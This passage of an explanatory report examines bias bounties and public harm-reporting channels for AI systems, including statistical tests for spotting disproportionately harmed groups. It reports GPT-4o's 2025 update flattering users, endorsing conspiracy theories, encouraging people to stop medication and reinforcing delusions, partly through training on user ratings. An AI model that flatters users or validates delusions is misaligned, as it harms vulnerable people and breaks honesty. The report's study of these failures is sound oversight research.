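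By the paper's formula, checking 1,000 submissions at that threshold with 95% confidence takes about 690 million labeled cases. This is a worst-case guarantee, so an organizer willing to accept more risk could use far fewer. The requirement grows slowly with the number of submissions, so checking a million would take only about 65% more data than checking a thousand.

The threshold has the same weakness as Twitter's points for reach. If ε is one percentage point, a group that makes up less than 1% of cases cannot qualify, even if *h* eliminates every mistake. The organizer could lower ε, but the formula requires eight times as much data each time ε is halved.

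### Two classroom trials

Globus-Harris and colleagues first tried a simplified version with 83 students at the University of Pennsylvania, who worked in 36 teams on US census data. One of the most successful teams cut the model's error from 28.0% to 16.7% with 15 fixes. However, 11.0 of those 11.3 percentage points came from the first two fixes, which covered all men and then all women, so most of the gain came from replacing a weak model for everybody rather than from finding a group it had neglected.

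In a larger trial in 2023, described in *Diversified Ensembling* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2024), 139 students in 45 teams predicted the incomes of people in southern US states. They had just over a month to improve a shared model, and each team also built its own. The teams sent in 6,914 submissions, and the shared model incorporated 20 of them, from 11 teams.

The shared model, which combined every team's work, was more accurate than any team's own model, but its error was only about 0.01% lower than the best team's.

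The trial gives better evidence that human judgment helps. If one team that automated its entire search is excluded, submissions about groups that students chose by hand succeeded 25.8% of the time, compared with 13.6% for groups that software found. People who understand how a model fails may contribute something that an automated search misses.

Students also made mistakes about what the method could fix. When they used sex to define a group, they chose women 96% of the time, often because they expected discrimination to affect women's pay. But the method only corrects wrong predictions, and a model can predict unfairly low pay quite accurately. An employer who set salaries with the resulting model could still perpetuate the discrimination.

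The data format probably caused another mistake. All 95 submissions that used hearing disability selected people *without* hearing loss, who were about 98% of the dataset. The census data uses 1 for people with the disability and 2 for people without it, and the students may have misread these codes.

The organizers also had to guard against malicious participants, because each submission contained code that ran on their server. They ran it in isolated containers, scanned it for suspicious commands and could trace every submission to a student. They reported no malicious entries. The worst security problem occurred when the team that had automated its search accidentally blocked the queue for everyone else by sending 3,137 submissions. Globus-Harris and colleagues recommend daily submission limits, which would also discourage guessing.

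But these students would have lost marks for cheating, and they had no money to gain. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how the system would work with anonymous strangers competing for large rewards. For a public contest, the organizers suggest having participants sign a legal agreement first.

### Why many chatbot harms don't fit

The method needs cases with known right answers (labeled data) and a numerical measure of how wrong each prediction is (a loss). Census records provide both because they list each person's actual income.

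Even Twitter's cropping model would have been a poor fit, because there is no established right answer for which of two faces a crop should show. The closest substitute is the record of where people looked, which Twitter used to train the model. If those people looked more at young, light-skinned faces, a submission that matched their viewing habits more closely would count as an improvement.

Conversations with chatbots are harder still. For the man whose chatbot fed his fear of his neighbors, there may be no single reply to mark as wrong. The company may not know which users are vulnerable in this way, so it can't easily check who belongs to the group. *h* would also have to be a better chatbot, and it isn't reasonable to expect his sister to build one.

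Some chatbot failures could fit this kind of bounty. An organizer could ask a chatbot the same 1,000 medical questions in English and Tagalog, have doctors mark the answers, and compare the error rates. A participant could then submit a model that makes fewer errors in Tagalog. This would work only if the questions resembled those Tagalog speakers ask. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth acknowledge that their method can't correct for a dataset that represents a group badly, though an error rate that stays high after many attempts suggests where to collect more data.

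### Bias bounties after Twitter

The organizers of Twitter's contest later founded Bias Buccaneers, a nonprofit that held one contest in 2022. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led the Twitter team, now heads another nonprofit, Humane Intelligence, which announced a series of ten contests in 2024. The US Department of Defense ran its own contest that year. The details below come from Kucenko and colleagues.

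| Contest | Task | Prize pool | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias Buccaneers, 2022 | Build a model that labels artificial faces by skin tone, perceived gender and age | $16,000 | None found |
| US Department of Defense, 2024 | Get a chatbot to show bias relevant to the department's work | $24,000 | Several kinds of bias, including against pregnant women |
| Humane Intelligence, first contest, 2024 | Find gaps in a set of harmful prompts and fill them, or predict which prompts will work | $9,900 | Winners in factuality, bias and misdirection |
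| Humane Intelligence with the counterterrorism company Revontulet, 2024 | Build a model that detects extremist images | $10,000 | Winners at two levels |
| Humane Intelligence with the Indian Forest Service, 2024 | Recommend sites for planting trees, or write about fairness in choosing them | $10,000 | Seven winners |

The Defense Department's contest came closest to testing a system the way its users would use it. For a month and a half, people in the United States could question an open-source language model through a chat window, without writing any code. Keith Hoodlet, a security professional, won the $9,000 first prize. He found that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men, often answering "yes, sir!"

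Hoodlet's result shows that a bounty can find social bias in a chatbot if the organizer asks for it. A contest only about bias also removes the quicker tasks that drew people away from it at DEF CON in 2023. The department said this would be the first of two contests, but Kucenko and colleagues found no information about the second.

Humane Intelligence gave contest entrants datasets rather than access to a deployed model. Its first contest drew on the 2023 DEF CON results and could help developers build better tests. The other two mostly rewarded people for building something useful, such as a detector of extremist propaganda. That work may be worth paying for, but a company doesn't learn from it how its own product treats people.

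The platform Bugcrowd also began selling private bias assessments in 2024. Companies and government agencies set the scope and choose how to rate severity, and vetted researchers earn more for more serious findings. The privacy could suit companies that fear bad publicity. It is unclear from the available information whether researchers may publish what they find, so the assessments may not meet Kenway and colleagues' condition of public disclosure.

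Most of these contests were open to the public, but the winners usually had backgrounds in engineering, data science or similar fields. Kucenko and colleagues want organizers to lower the technical barriers and offer training, and they praise Humane Intelligence for setting tasks at several levels. They also warn that a company trying to keep out weak reports might exclude people who can't code but know the bias from experience. The forestry contest had a level that required only an essay, which let in more people, but entrants wrote about where to plant trees rather than about harm a system had done to them.

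## What do affected people report that invited testers miss?

People affected by an AI system report harm that arises in ordinary use, including kinds nobody thought to test for. In April 2025, ChatGPT users complained within days about an update that had done well in OpenAI's tests but made the model flatter people and validate bad ideas. Reports that users' delusions had grown over weeks of conversation took much longer to get a response. Studies of doctors, YouTube viewers and Reddit users suggest that such reports can reveal real patterns, although most people never send one.

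### From single complaints to action

Dai and colleagues describe a full version of open harm reporting, which they call aggregated individual reporting. People affected by a particular system report specific experiences they think were harmful. Whoever runs the channel combines these reports over time to learn how the system behaves, and acts on certain results, for example by withdrawing an update or starting an investigation.

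The people affected can include non-users. For ChatGPT, they might include users' families, and a report might cover weeks of conversation rather than one bad answer. In one of the paper's sample reports, the model has been calling the sender's partner a "chosen one" for two weeks. The sister whose brother feared his neighbors could send a similar report without measuring a success rate or proposing a fix.

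Her report would prove little by itself. But if 300 other families described the same slide from sympathy to agreement, and most of the cases began after the same update, OpenAI would have good reason to examine that update. Deciding how many reports are enough is a statistical problem that vaccine safety systems also face.

Many complaint systems do not get this far. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends complaints about banks to those banks, which must respond. Researchers who analyzed the complaints in aggregate found worrying trends, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that followed. A bank can settle with each customer who complains and keep the practice that caused the complaints.

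Incident databases are limited in a different way, since they mostly record news events and cover every kind of AI system. Two examples are the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from the public, and a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, which collects AI news from around the world. One entry records that police in New Orleans used banned facial recognition software, which was a police decision rather than a software error.

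Counting such entries gives a rough idea of which harms make the news, but it can't show that a chatbot gives worse medical advice in Tagalog than in English, because hardly any of those conversations become news. Dai and colleagues know of no public channel in mainstream use that does all three parts of the job for an AI system.

### Who runs the channel

| Who runs it | Example | What they can do | Main weakness |
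|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | OpenAI collects reports about ChatGPT | Compare reports with its own data and change the system | It can define the problem narrowly, ignore the results or keep them secret |
| A customer organization | A hospital collects doctors' reports about software that writes their notes | Change how staff use the product and press the supplier for a fix | It can't repair the product itself |
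| An outsider | A nonprofit collects loan applicants' reports about a bank's algorithm | Publish the findings or support a lawsuit | It knows little beyond the reports and may run out of money |

If complaints about a chatbot double in a week, the developer can check whether it released an update that week. An outsider may be unable to tell whether the model changed or a newspaper article led more people to complain, but has less reason than the developer to hide the cause.

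Developers can also study conversations directly. Anthropic's Clio system, for example, groups users' chats by topic to find unexpected uses. But reports are still useful because a transcript may not reveal what happened after the chat ended. A user's conversations might look friendly to a reviewer who doesn't know that the user has stopped going to work.

Even a company that has the transcripts may not have enough people to read the alarming ones. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, only a few people at OpenAI had the job of searching millions of messages, and they couldn't keep up.

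### The update that flattered its users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

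Some users noticed that the model had become worse at quantitative tasks. Others posted replies in which it endorsed conspiracy theories or encouraged people to stop taking their medication. Some then wrote prompts to test how far the model's flattery would go, as a red-teamer might.

Dai and colleagues connect this to what Shen and colleagues (2021) call "everyday algorithm auditing". Ordinary users notice that a system is behaving badly, post examples and check one another's, using what they know from their own lives and jobs. People did this in 2020 when they tested Twitter's photo cropping on different faces.

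Likes and reposts on Twitter were a crude form of aggregation, showing that many people had the same problem and agreed that it was bad. Dai and colleagues suspect that this helps explain why OpenAI acted so decisively. OpenAI cites internal signals as well as user feedback, so it is hard to know how much the posts mattered.

OpenAI watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

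This problem was unusually easy to publicize because it seemed to affect everyone and a screenshot of a chatbot praising a terrible idea is funny. If an update had instead made the chatbot give bad advice to people with a rare disease, few users would have seen the problem and even fewer would have shared it. A company that relies on viral posts will tend to miss failures of that kind.

### What OpenAI's testing had missed

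Before OpenAI released the update, its standard tests of the model's behavior generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also tested the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health.

OpenAI used outside red-teamers for frontier models and risky new kinds of product. An update to an existing model's personality probably didn't qualify.

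Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off". Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI weighed their impressions against good test scores and a trial in which a small number of users seemed to like the new version. It released the update and later called that decision wrong.

Testers can notice this kind of problem. In this case they noticed part of it, but OpenAI overruled them. Public complaints added many specific examples, which were harder to dismiss than a few testers' impressions.

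User feedback also seems to have contributed to the problem. The update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. A rating given straight after an answer mostly measures whether the user liked it, so it does little to reveal when an answer does harm by pleasing the user. A company may therefore still need harm reports even if it collects millions of ratings.

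OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a release over problems with a model's behavior, even if the metrics looked good and the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also proposed an optional early trial for users who wanted to give direct feedback.

### Delusions that grew over weeks

Rolling Stone reported in May 2025 that people on Reddit were describing severe mental health crises in which users had developed spiritual delusions while talking to ChatGPT. Many of the cases had been going on for weeks, so the April update couldn't fully explain them.

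These reports were harder to act on than the complaints about flattery, because OpenAI could undo one update more easily than the effects of long conversations. They were also harder to combine. Dai and colleagues suggest that Reddit posts and magazine features emphasize individual stories, which are less convincing evidence of a systematic problem than thousands of people posting similar screenshots.

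The person most affected may be the least likely to complain. Someone who believes a chatbot has chosen them for a mission may be grateful to it, so the report has to come from a relative or friend. A feedback button inside the user's own chat is unlikely to reach that relative or friend.

Landymore's *OpenAI Admits ChatGPT Missed Signs of Delusions in Users* reports that OpenAI gave the same stock response for more than a month before admitting that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion. In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.07% of users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

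Raicu, who directs the internet ethics program at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently said 800 million people use ChatGPT each week. Of that number, 0.07% is about 560,000 people.

ChatGPT didn't necessarily make all 560,000 people ill. Some would have had symptoms anyway, and OpenAI warns that its methods for finding such rare conversations produce false alarms. For example, if 0.02% of users really show these signs, a method that finds all of them but also wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else would report the same 0.07%. About 70% of the people it flagged would be false alarms.

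OpenAI also changed the model. Clinicians compared answers in difficult mental health conversations and found 39% fewer undesirable responses from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. On OpenAI's automated test, the share of acceptable responses rose from 27% with the previous version of GPT-5 to 92% with the updated one. OpenAI selected these hard cases, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so the size of the improvement in everyday use is less certain.

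OpenAI now includes emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide in its standard tests for new models. This is probably the most lasting of these changes, because OpenAI will check each new model before release for harms that people reported after earlier releases.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) announced that adult users would soon be able to name a trusted contact. OpenAI has since launched the feature, which can alert that person when the user may need support. It might have helped the brother if he had named his sister. But the alert goes from ChatGPT to the family, so she would still need another way to report a problem to OpenAI.

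### What doctors and chat logs add

Medical evidence is beginning to support the online accounts. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis, then started asking it for personal advice.

Over eight weeks, one ChatGPT user came to believe that he belonged to an international resistance movement. He also thought he had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. He recovered after treatment in a psychiatric ward, and seven months after leaving he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

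One case can't establish that ChatGPT caused the mania, and mania often first appears in young adults. But Østergaard's account makes a sudden relapse of a known illness an unlikely explanation, and the doctors found no drug use or physical disorder.

Other evidence suggests that such cases are uncommon. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study at one large medical center, where 61% of the cases involved a first episode of psychosis. These patients may have no diagnosis that would prompt their families to watch for trouble.

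*Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes an analysis of chat logs in which chatbots frequently reinforced delusional and even dangerous beliefs. The logs came from people who had become delusional, so researchers can use them to study how such conversations develop, but not to estimate how often they happen among all users.

### Could anyone have noticed sooner?

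Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tried to answer this in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, using 137,154 posts by 89,346 users on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum from December 2022 through November 2025. They used software to find recurring topics without a preset list and tracked each topic's share of daily posts. They then checked whether the trends changed around major model releases.

Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or emotional support rose from 0.7% of the total in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both shares began to climb around May 13, 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. The two groups were mostly separate, and only 364 posts fit both topics.

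The researchers also built a monitoring system that used only the posts available at each date. On October 29, 2024, six months before the sycophantic update, it would have flagged the growth in therapy posts.

That is encouraging, but the researchers chose to monitor therapy because they already knew it had become important. An alarm about posts expressing gratitude to ChatGPT would have sounded at about the same time, and nobody would have had an obvious reason to investigate it. When the system used topics learned only from the forum's first 16 weeks, it never raised an alarm about therapy.

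OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4o had already discussed emotional reliance as a possible risk that August, before the October alarm would have gone off. The alarm could still have shown that the risk was growing, which might have justified testing for it sooner.

Forum users also post whatever they think is worth sharing, which isn't always harm. About 20% of the therapy posts that weren't also about companionship described a positive effect on the writer's life, compared with 1.8% of all posts. A rise in therapy posts is a good reason to look for harm, but it doesn't establish that there is any.

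Public posts can show how much something matters to people, though. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and over about a week users wrote 1,332 posts complaining about the new model, the loss of the old one or missing conversations. At least 406 of the posts (30%) involved emotional support or attachment. The following month, OpenAI's economists published a study that found only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. A company that judged importance by message counts alone could easily have underestimated the reaction.

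A sudden wave of complaints could also come from an organized campaign. People flood review sites with hostile ratings to punish companies, and they could do the same to a harm-reporting channel, though there is no sign of this in the GPT-5 case. Prolific posters weren't a major problem in the Reddit data as a whole, since the typical user posted once and only 32 posted more than 50 times. But Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated, and analyzing their posts can't reveal what happened to people who never post there.

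Broader searches of social media find many kinds of complaints. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) sorted 575,000 posts about AI harms from an 18-month period into overlapping categories.

| Complaint | Posts | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration and dissatisfaction | 259,820 | 45% |
| Made-up or inaccurate answers | 94,005 | 16% |
| Psychological distress and emotional harm | 82,024 | 14% |
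| Privacy violations and data abuse | 73,815 | 13% |
| Bias and discrimination | 70,157 | 12% |
| Copyright and harm to creative workers | 9,157 | 2% |

The largest category of complaints is also the vaguest, so readers would have to get through a lot of general annoyance to find the specific ones. In *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, Noshin and Sultana (2026) found Reddit users who said that ChatGPT had induced delusions or addiction, or had blamed them for its own limitations. A tester who spends an hour with a model is unlikely to become addicted to it.

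### What doctors told a hospital about its AI scribes

A dedicated channel can collect reports that would never go viral. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied comments that doctors at a large US hospital system typed between June 2024 and October 2025 into an AI scribe, an app that listens to medical appointments and writes the doctor's notes.

The data covered 50,123 appointments with 470 doctors. Only 55 of the doctors left comments. They left 467 in total, on fewer than 1% of appointments. The researchers removed 77 comments that weren't about safety and used software to group the rest by subject.

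The largest group, 72 comments, concerned medication. Doctors reported misspelled drug names, wrong doses, and missing detail on how a patient should gradually stop taking a drug. Other comments described notes that contained invented medical conditions or mixed up the patient's history with a caregiver's. The doctors could catch these errors because they had been in the room. An invited tester would have to recreate the appointment and could easily leave out details such as a relative's interruptions.

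The second-largest group, with 67 comments, was about sleep medicine, but one sleep specialist seems to have written many of them. The group's size is therefore weak evidence that the scribe is worse at sleep medicine than at other subjects. Across all subjects, a single doctor wrote 151 of the 467 comments, nearly a third.

The silence of the other 415 doctors is just as hard to interpret, because they may have had no problems or may have corrected the notes without commenting. The 72 medication comments amount to 0.14% of appointments, but if doctors reported only one such error in 20, the true figure would be about 2.9%. Dai and colleagues treat the comments as evidence that safety problems exist but do not estimate how common they are.

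A separate survey drew 428 responses from 279 doctors, most of whom used other companies' scribes. Some raised similar worries about accuracy, but others said the software reduced typing mistakes and let them concentrate on the patient. A channel that collects only error reports would miss those benefits, which the hospital needs to know about before deciding whether to restrict the product. The hospital could instead tell doctors to check every drug and dose, and pass the examples to the supplier.

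### What YouTube viewers regretted

The hospital knew how many appointments there had been, but outsiders usually don't have such a total. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, got one for its study of YouTube's recommendation algorithm. Volunteers installed a browser extension called RegretsReporter, which counted the videos they watched and gave them a button to click when they regretted watching one. Mozilla could then calculate the rate of reported regrets.

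Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021) reports that 37,380 people installed the extension and 1,662 of them, about 4%, sent a total of 3,362 reports between July 2020 and May 2021. Mozilla left "regret" undefined so that people could decide for themselves what counted as a bad experience.

Recommended videos accounted for 71% of the reports. YouTube had said that recommendations drove at least 70% of viewing time, so we would expect about that share even if recommended videos were no worse than others. The rates are better evidence, because volunteers regretted 13.9 of every 10,000 recommended videos they watched, compared with 9.6 of every 10,000 they found by searching. Mozilla describes the difference as 40%, though these figures give about 45%.

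The rate was also higher in countries where English isn't the main language, at 17.5 per 10,000 videos compared with 11.0. Few testers would have gathered evidence from so many countries. However, Mozilla acknowledges that people in some countries may report videos more readily than people in others. The volunteers also chose to join a campaigning organization's investigation, so they may have been more critical of YouTube than most viewers.

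Research assistants reviewed about a third of the reports. Mozilla estimated from these that 12.2% of the reported videos broke YouTube's rules on what can be posted or recommended. The rest may include many videos that people just disliked. But some reports described a pattern that no single video would reveal. One volunteer, who mostly watched wilderness survival videos, said that YouTube kept recommending extreme right-wing channels.

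Mozilla excluded its two most active volunteers from its analysis. They had sent 231 and 109 reports, while the next most active sent 65. Excluding them made the results more representative of the other volunteers, but a person who reports constantly may be the one having the worst experience.

YouTube responded to the findings in public statements but never said whether they had led it to change the algorithm. Mozilla could keep up the pressure for a while, and in September 2022 it published a second report, on how much control people have over what YouTube recommends. Most outside projects have less money. UberCheats, a browser extension that had won praise, no longer exists. DriversSeat, which collected data on what ride-hailing drivers earn, survives as FairFare, and FairFare's data has helped drivers organize and influenced legislation. Dai and colleagues couldn't establish whether anyone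 used the data that drivers had contributed under the old name.

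## When do many reports show a fault in the system?

Reports point to a fault when one group of users sends many more of them than its share of all users would predict, and differences in reporting habits are too small to explain the gap. Investigators can make this comparison without knowing how many people didn't report harm. A statistical test based on it would have flagged heart inflammation in vaccinated young men after 61 reports. But the test requires data on each group's share of users. It can also flag a group that reports more often but isn't harmed more, and it misses harm that affects every group equally.

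### Why silence can cancel out

Suppose a chatbot has a million users, of whom 100,000 are teenagers. Over a year its advice harms 3% of the teenagers and 1% of the adults, or 3,000 teenagers and 9,000 adults. If one in ten of the people harmed sends a report, the developer gets 300 reports from teenagers and 900 from adults. If only one in 100 does, the developer gets 30 from teenagers and 90 from adults. Either way, teenagers send 25% of the reports, although they are 10% of the users.

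Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) use this comparison in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* to find groups that a system harms disproportionately. Each group makes up a share μ⁰ of all users and sends a share μ of the reports. They test whether μ is greater than β × μ⁰, where β is a factor the organizer chooses. If teenagers are 10% of users and β = 1.75, this means testing for evidence that teenagers send more than 17.5% of the reports.

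The organizer wants to know the group's relative risk, which is its rate of harm divided by the rate for all users. For the teenagers, this is 3% ÷ 1.2% = 2.5. Inferring relative risk from reports takes four steps.

1. A group's share of reports divided by its share of users (μ/μ⁰) equals its reporting rate divided by the average reporting rate. Teenagers send 25% of the reports and are 10% of the users, so they report at 2.5 times the average rate.
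2. A group's reporting rate is its rate of harm multiplied by its number of reports per harm. For the teenagers, this is 3% × 0.1 = 0.3%.
3. So μ/μ⁰ equals the group's relative risk multiplied by a second ratio, the group's reports per harm divided by the population's.
4. If that second ratio is at most *b*, the relative risk is at least (μ/μ⁰)/*b*. When μ/μ⁰ is greater than β, the relative risk is therefore greater than β/*b*.

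For example, suppose β is 1.75 and the organizer is confident that no group sends more than 1.25 times the average number of reports per harm. If a group's share of reports passes the test, its relative risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4, so its members are harmed at least 40% more often than the average user. If *b* could be as high as 1.75, the same result would not show that the group's risk is above average.

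The number of reports per harm includes reports from people who suffered no harm. The test can therefore tolerate mistaken and malicious reports, as long as they don't come much more often from one group than from others.

### When one group complains more

The value of *b* is an assumption that the reports can't confirm. The table below shows three very different situations, each producing a year of reports from the same 100,000 teenagers and 900,000 adults. In all three, 9,000 adults are harmed and one in ten of them reports it.

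| Situation | Teenagers harmed | Teenagers who report | Reports from teenagers | Reports from adults | Teenagers' share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers suffer more | 3,000 | 1 in 10 | 300 | 900 | 25% |
| Teenagers complain more | 1,000 | 3 in 10 | 300 | 900 | 25% |
| Teenagers suffer more but complain less | 3,000 | 1 in 30 | 100 | 900 | 10% |

The developer gets the same reports whether teenagers are harmed more or only complain more. If they only complain more, an organizer who assumed that *b* was 1.25 would still conclude that teenagers faced at least 1.4 times the average risk. The conclusion is wrong because teenagers' ratio of reports to harms is actually 2.5 times the average, far more than *b* allows. One popular video telling teenagers how to complain could raise their reporting this much.

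When the chatbot harms teenagers at three times the adult rate but teenagers are less likely to report it, the test finds nothing. A test that raises no alarm is therefore weak evidence that a system treats people equally.

Reporting rates can differ widely between places. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau received 6.6 million complaints about financial companies in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). Georgia has about 3.2% of the US population but accounted for 7.8% of the complaints. Its residents filed roughly 22 times as many complaints per person as Vermont's.

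With β = 2, the test would flag Georgia. Its residents may really have more trouble with their credit records, but the bureau also blames credit-repair businesses and others for misusing the system. If such businesses were especially active in Georgia, *b* could easily exceed 2. Assuming 1.25 looks optimistic for any channel that outsiders can flood.

### Checking after every report

Analysts who wait a year to examine a channel's reports may allow a year of avoidable harm, so it makes sense to check often. But if an ordinary statistical test has a 10% risk of a false alarm, that figure applies only to a single check. An analyst who ran the test on ten separate batches of reports would have about a 65% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). Rechecking the same collection of reports as it grows raises the risk more slowly, because the checks share data, but with enough checks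 a false alarm becomes practically certain.

A sequential test keeps the total risk of a false alarm below the limit, however often someone checks. Dai and colleagues compare three such tests, and the one that works best overall resembles a series of bets.

Imagine an analyst who starts with $1 and bets, before each report arrives, that it will come from a teenager. After each report, the analyst's money is multiplied by

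1 + λ(*x* − βμ⁰)

Here *x* is 1 if the report came from a teenager and 0 if it didn't, and λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. With βμ⁰ = 0.175 and λ = 0.5, the analyst gains about 41% when a teenager reports and loses about 9% when an adult does. If teenagers send exactly 17.5% of the reports, the gains and losses balance on average. If they send fewer, the analyst tends to lose.

If the bets are fair or worse, the analyst has at most a 10% chance of turning $1 into $10, no matter how long they play. Reaching $10 is therefore good evidence that the bets were better than fair, and so that teenagers send more than 17.5% of the reports.

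An analyst who tracks 29 groups has 29 chances of a false alarm from a lucky streak. To keep the total risk at 10%, the analyst allows each group 1/29 of that risk and raises an alarm only when a group's $1 has grown to $290. In practice, the test adds logarithms instead of multiplying dollars, so the threshold is ln(290), or about 5.67.

If teenagers send 25% of the reports, the analyst's money grows by about 1.8% per report and reaches $290 after roughly 320 reports. An analyst who tracked only teenagers would need about 130 reports. Beyond 29 groups, the number of reports needed rises slowly, and doubling to 58 groups would add only about 40. The actual test also adjusts λ as reports arrive, so the bet on a group increases if that group keeps appearing.

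An alarm therefore takes longer when fewer harmed users report. If one in ten harmed users reports, the chatbot's developer gets 1,200 reports a year and could expect an alarm in about three months. If only one in 100 does, the alarm takes more than two and a half years.

Small groups also take longer to flag. A group that makes up 1% of users and sends 2.5% of reports is as over-represented as the teenagers, but flagging it with the same bets would take about 4,000 reports. That is still better than the bias-bounty algorithm, whose threshold can exclude small groups completely.

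### Heart inflammation after vaccination

Dai and colleagues tried the test on the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), the US database of health problems after vaccination. They processed the reports that mentioned both a COVID-19 vaccine and myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in the order they arrived. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, and allowed a 10% risk of any false alarm.

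The table gives the total number of myocarditis reports the betting test needed before it flagged each group, with the date in 2021.

| β | Men aged 18 to 29 | Boys aged 12 to 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 61 reports (March 23) | 241 reports (May 8) |
| 2.5 | 69 reports (March 28) | 259 reports (May 11) |
| 3.0 | 80 reports (April 5) | 302 reports (May 15) |

The boys came later partly because regulators didn't authorize a vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds until May. An organizer can start with a low β and then raise it to find out how severe the imbalance is, because running the test again on the same reports with a higher β doesn't weaken the guarantee.

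The result doesn't depend much on a lucky order of reports. The researchers shuffled the reports 100 times, and in about 80 of the shuffles the betting test raised an alarm within the first 100 reports.

Doctors began describing individual cases in early 2021, but studies that identified young men as the group most at risk came later. The test could plausibly have identified this group sooner and with less data. However, the researchers searched for myocarditis because they already knew it mattered, as did the researchers who looked for therapy posts on Reddit. An official in March 2021 would have needed the early case descriptions to know what to test for.

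A flag here shows only that some of the reported cases are real, not that the vaccine caused them. The researchers assumed that no group sends mistaken reports at more than twice the average reporting rate, so if a group's share of reports is more than twice its share of vaccinated people, mistaken reports can't explain all of it. But myocarditis also occurs in people who haven't had a vaccine, and if it is more common in young men, they would be over-represented even if the vaccine were harmless. Existing vaccine monitoring usually compares reports with the historical rate of a symptom, which helps with this problem.

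The groups' shares of vaccinated people were also estimates. The government published vaccination figures by age and by sex but not for the two combined, so the researchers multiplied each age group's share by each sex's share. If men made up 49% of all vaccinated people but 45% of those aged 18 to 29, multiplying would overstate young men's share and delay the alarm.

### Simulated complaints about mortgages

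Nobody knows which of the vaccine reports were right, so they can't be used to measure how well the test works when some reports are misleading. Dai and colleagues therefore also used US mortgage records, where they could calculate the true rate of harm for each group. The news organization The Markup had found large racial disparities in 2019 loan approvals, even among applicants with healthy finances.

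The researchers used 183,000 loan applications made to three of the largest lenders and divided the applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted it as harm when a lender rejected someone whose debts were low relative to their income. There were no real complaints, so they simulated them in three ways. In the first, the share of rejected applicants who complained fell from 90% of those with healthy finances to 10% of those who were struggling. In the second, every rejected applicant complained. In the third, the share rose from 10% of those with healthy finances to 90% of those who were struggling, which made misleading complaints the most common.

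The table gives the average number of reports before the betting test raised its first alarm, and the true relative risk of the group it flagged.

| Who complains | β = 1.2 | β = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 638 reports, relative risk 1.70 | 16,425 reports, relative risk 1.98 |
| Every rejected applicant | 519 reports, relative risk 1.65 | 9,977 reports, relative risk 1.89 |
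| Mostly applicants who are struggling | 403 reports, relative risk 1.65 | 4,629 reports, relative risk 1.76 |

The test flagged groups that really did have a much higher rate of harm, even when most complaints came from people who had not been harmed. This result is better than the theoretical guarantee. When every rejected applicant complained, one group's ratio of reports to harms was 2.3 times the average, so an alarm at β = 1.8 guaranteed only that the group's relative risk was at least 1.8 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 0.78, which is compatible with the group suffering less harm than average.

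A quicker test, which relies on an approximation that is accurate only for large numbers of reports, did worse. In one setting with mostly misleading complaints, it raised an alarm after an average of 271 reports. The groups it flagged had an average relative risk of 1.05, meaning they were barely worse off than anyone else.

The simulation also made an important assumption that favoured the test. A rejected applicant's likelihood of complaining depended only on their finances, not on their race, sex or age. Real groups may differ in how much they trust the channel, whether they have heard of it and whether they have time to use it.

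The harm rate can also mislead because it counts rejected healthy applicants as a share of the whole group. A group with a larger share of healthy applicants can therefore look worse even if lenders treat everyone alike. If lenders reject 10% of healthy applicants in every group, the harm rate is 6% in a group where 60% of applicants are healthy and 4% in a group where 40% are. Before accusing a bank of discrimination, an investigator would have to compare the groups' rejection rates among healthy applicants only.

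### What an AI developer would have to disclose

To run this test on a chatbot, an outsider would need to know each group's share of the users. The developer could publish these shares without revealing its total number of users or their conversations. For instance, it could report that 10% of users are teenagers and 4% write mainly in Tagalog, and update the figures as they change.

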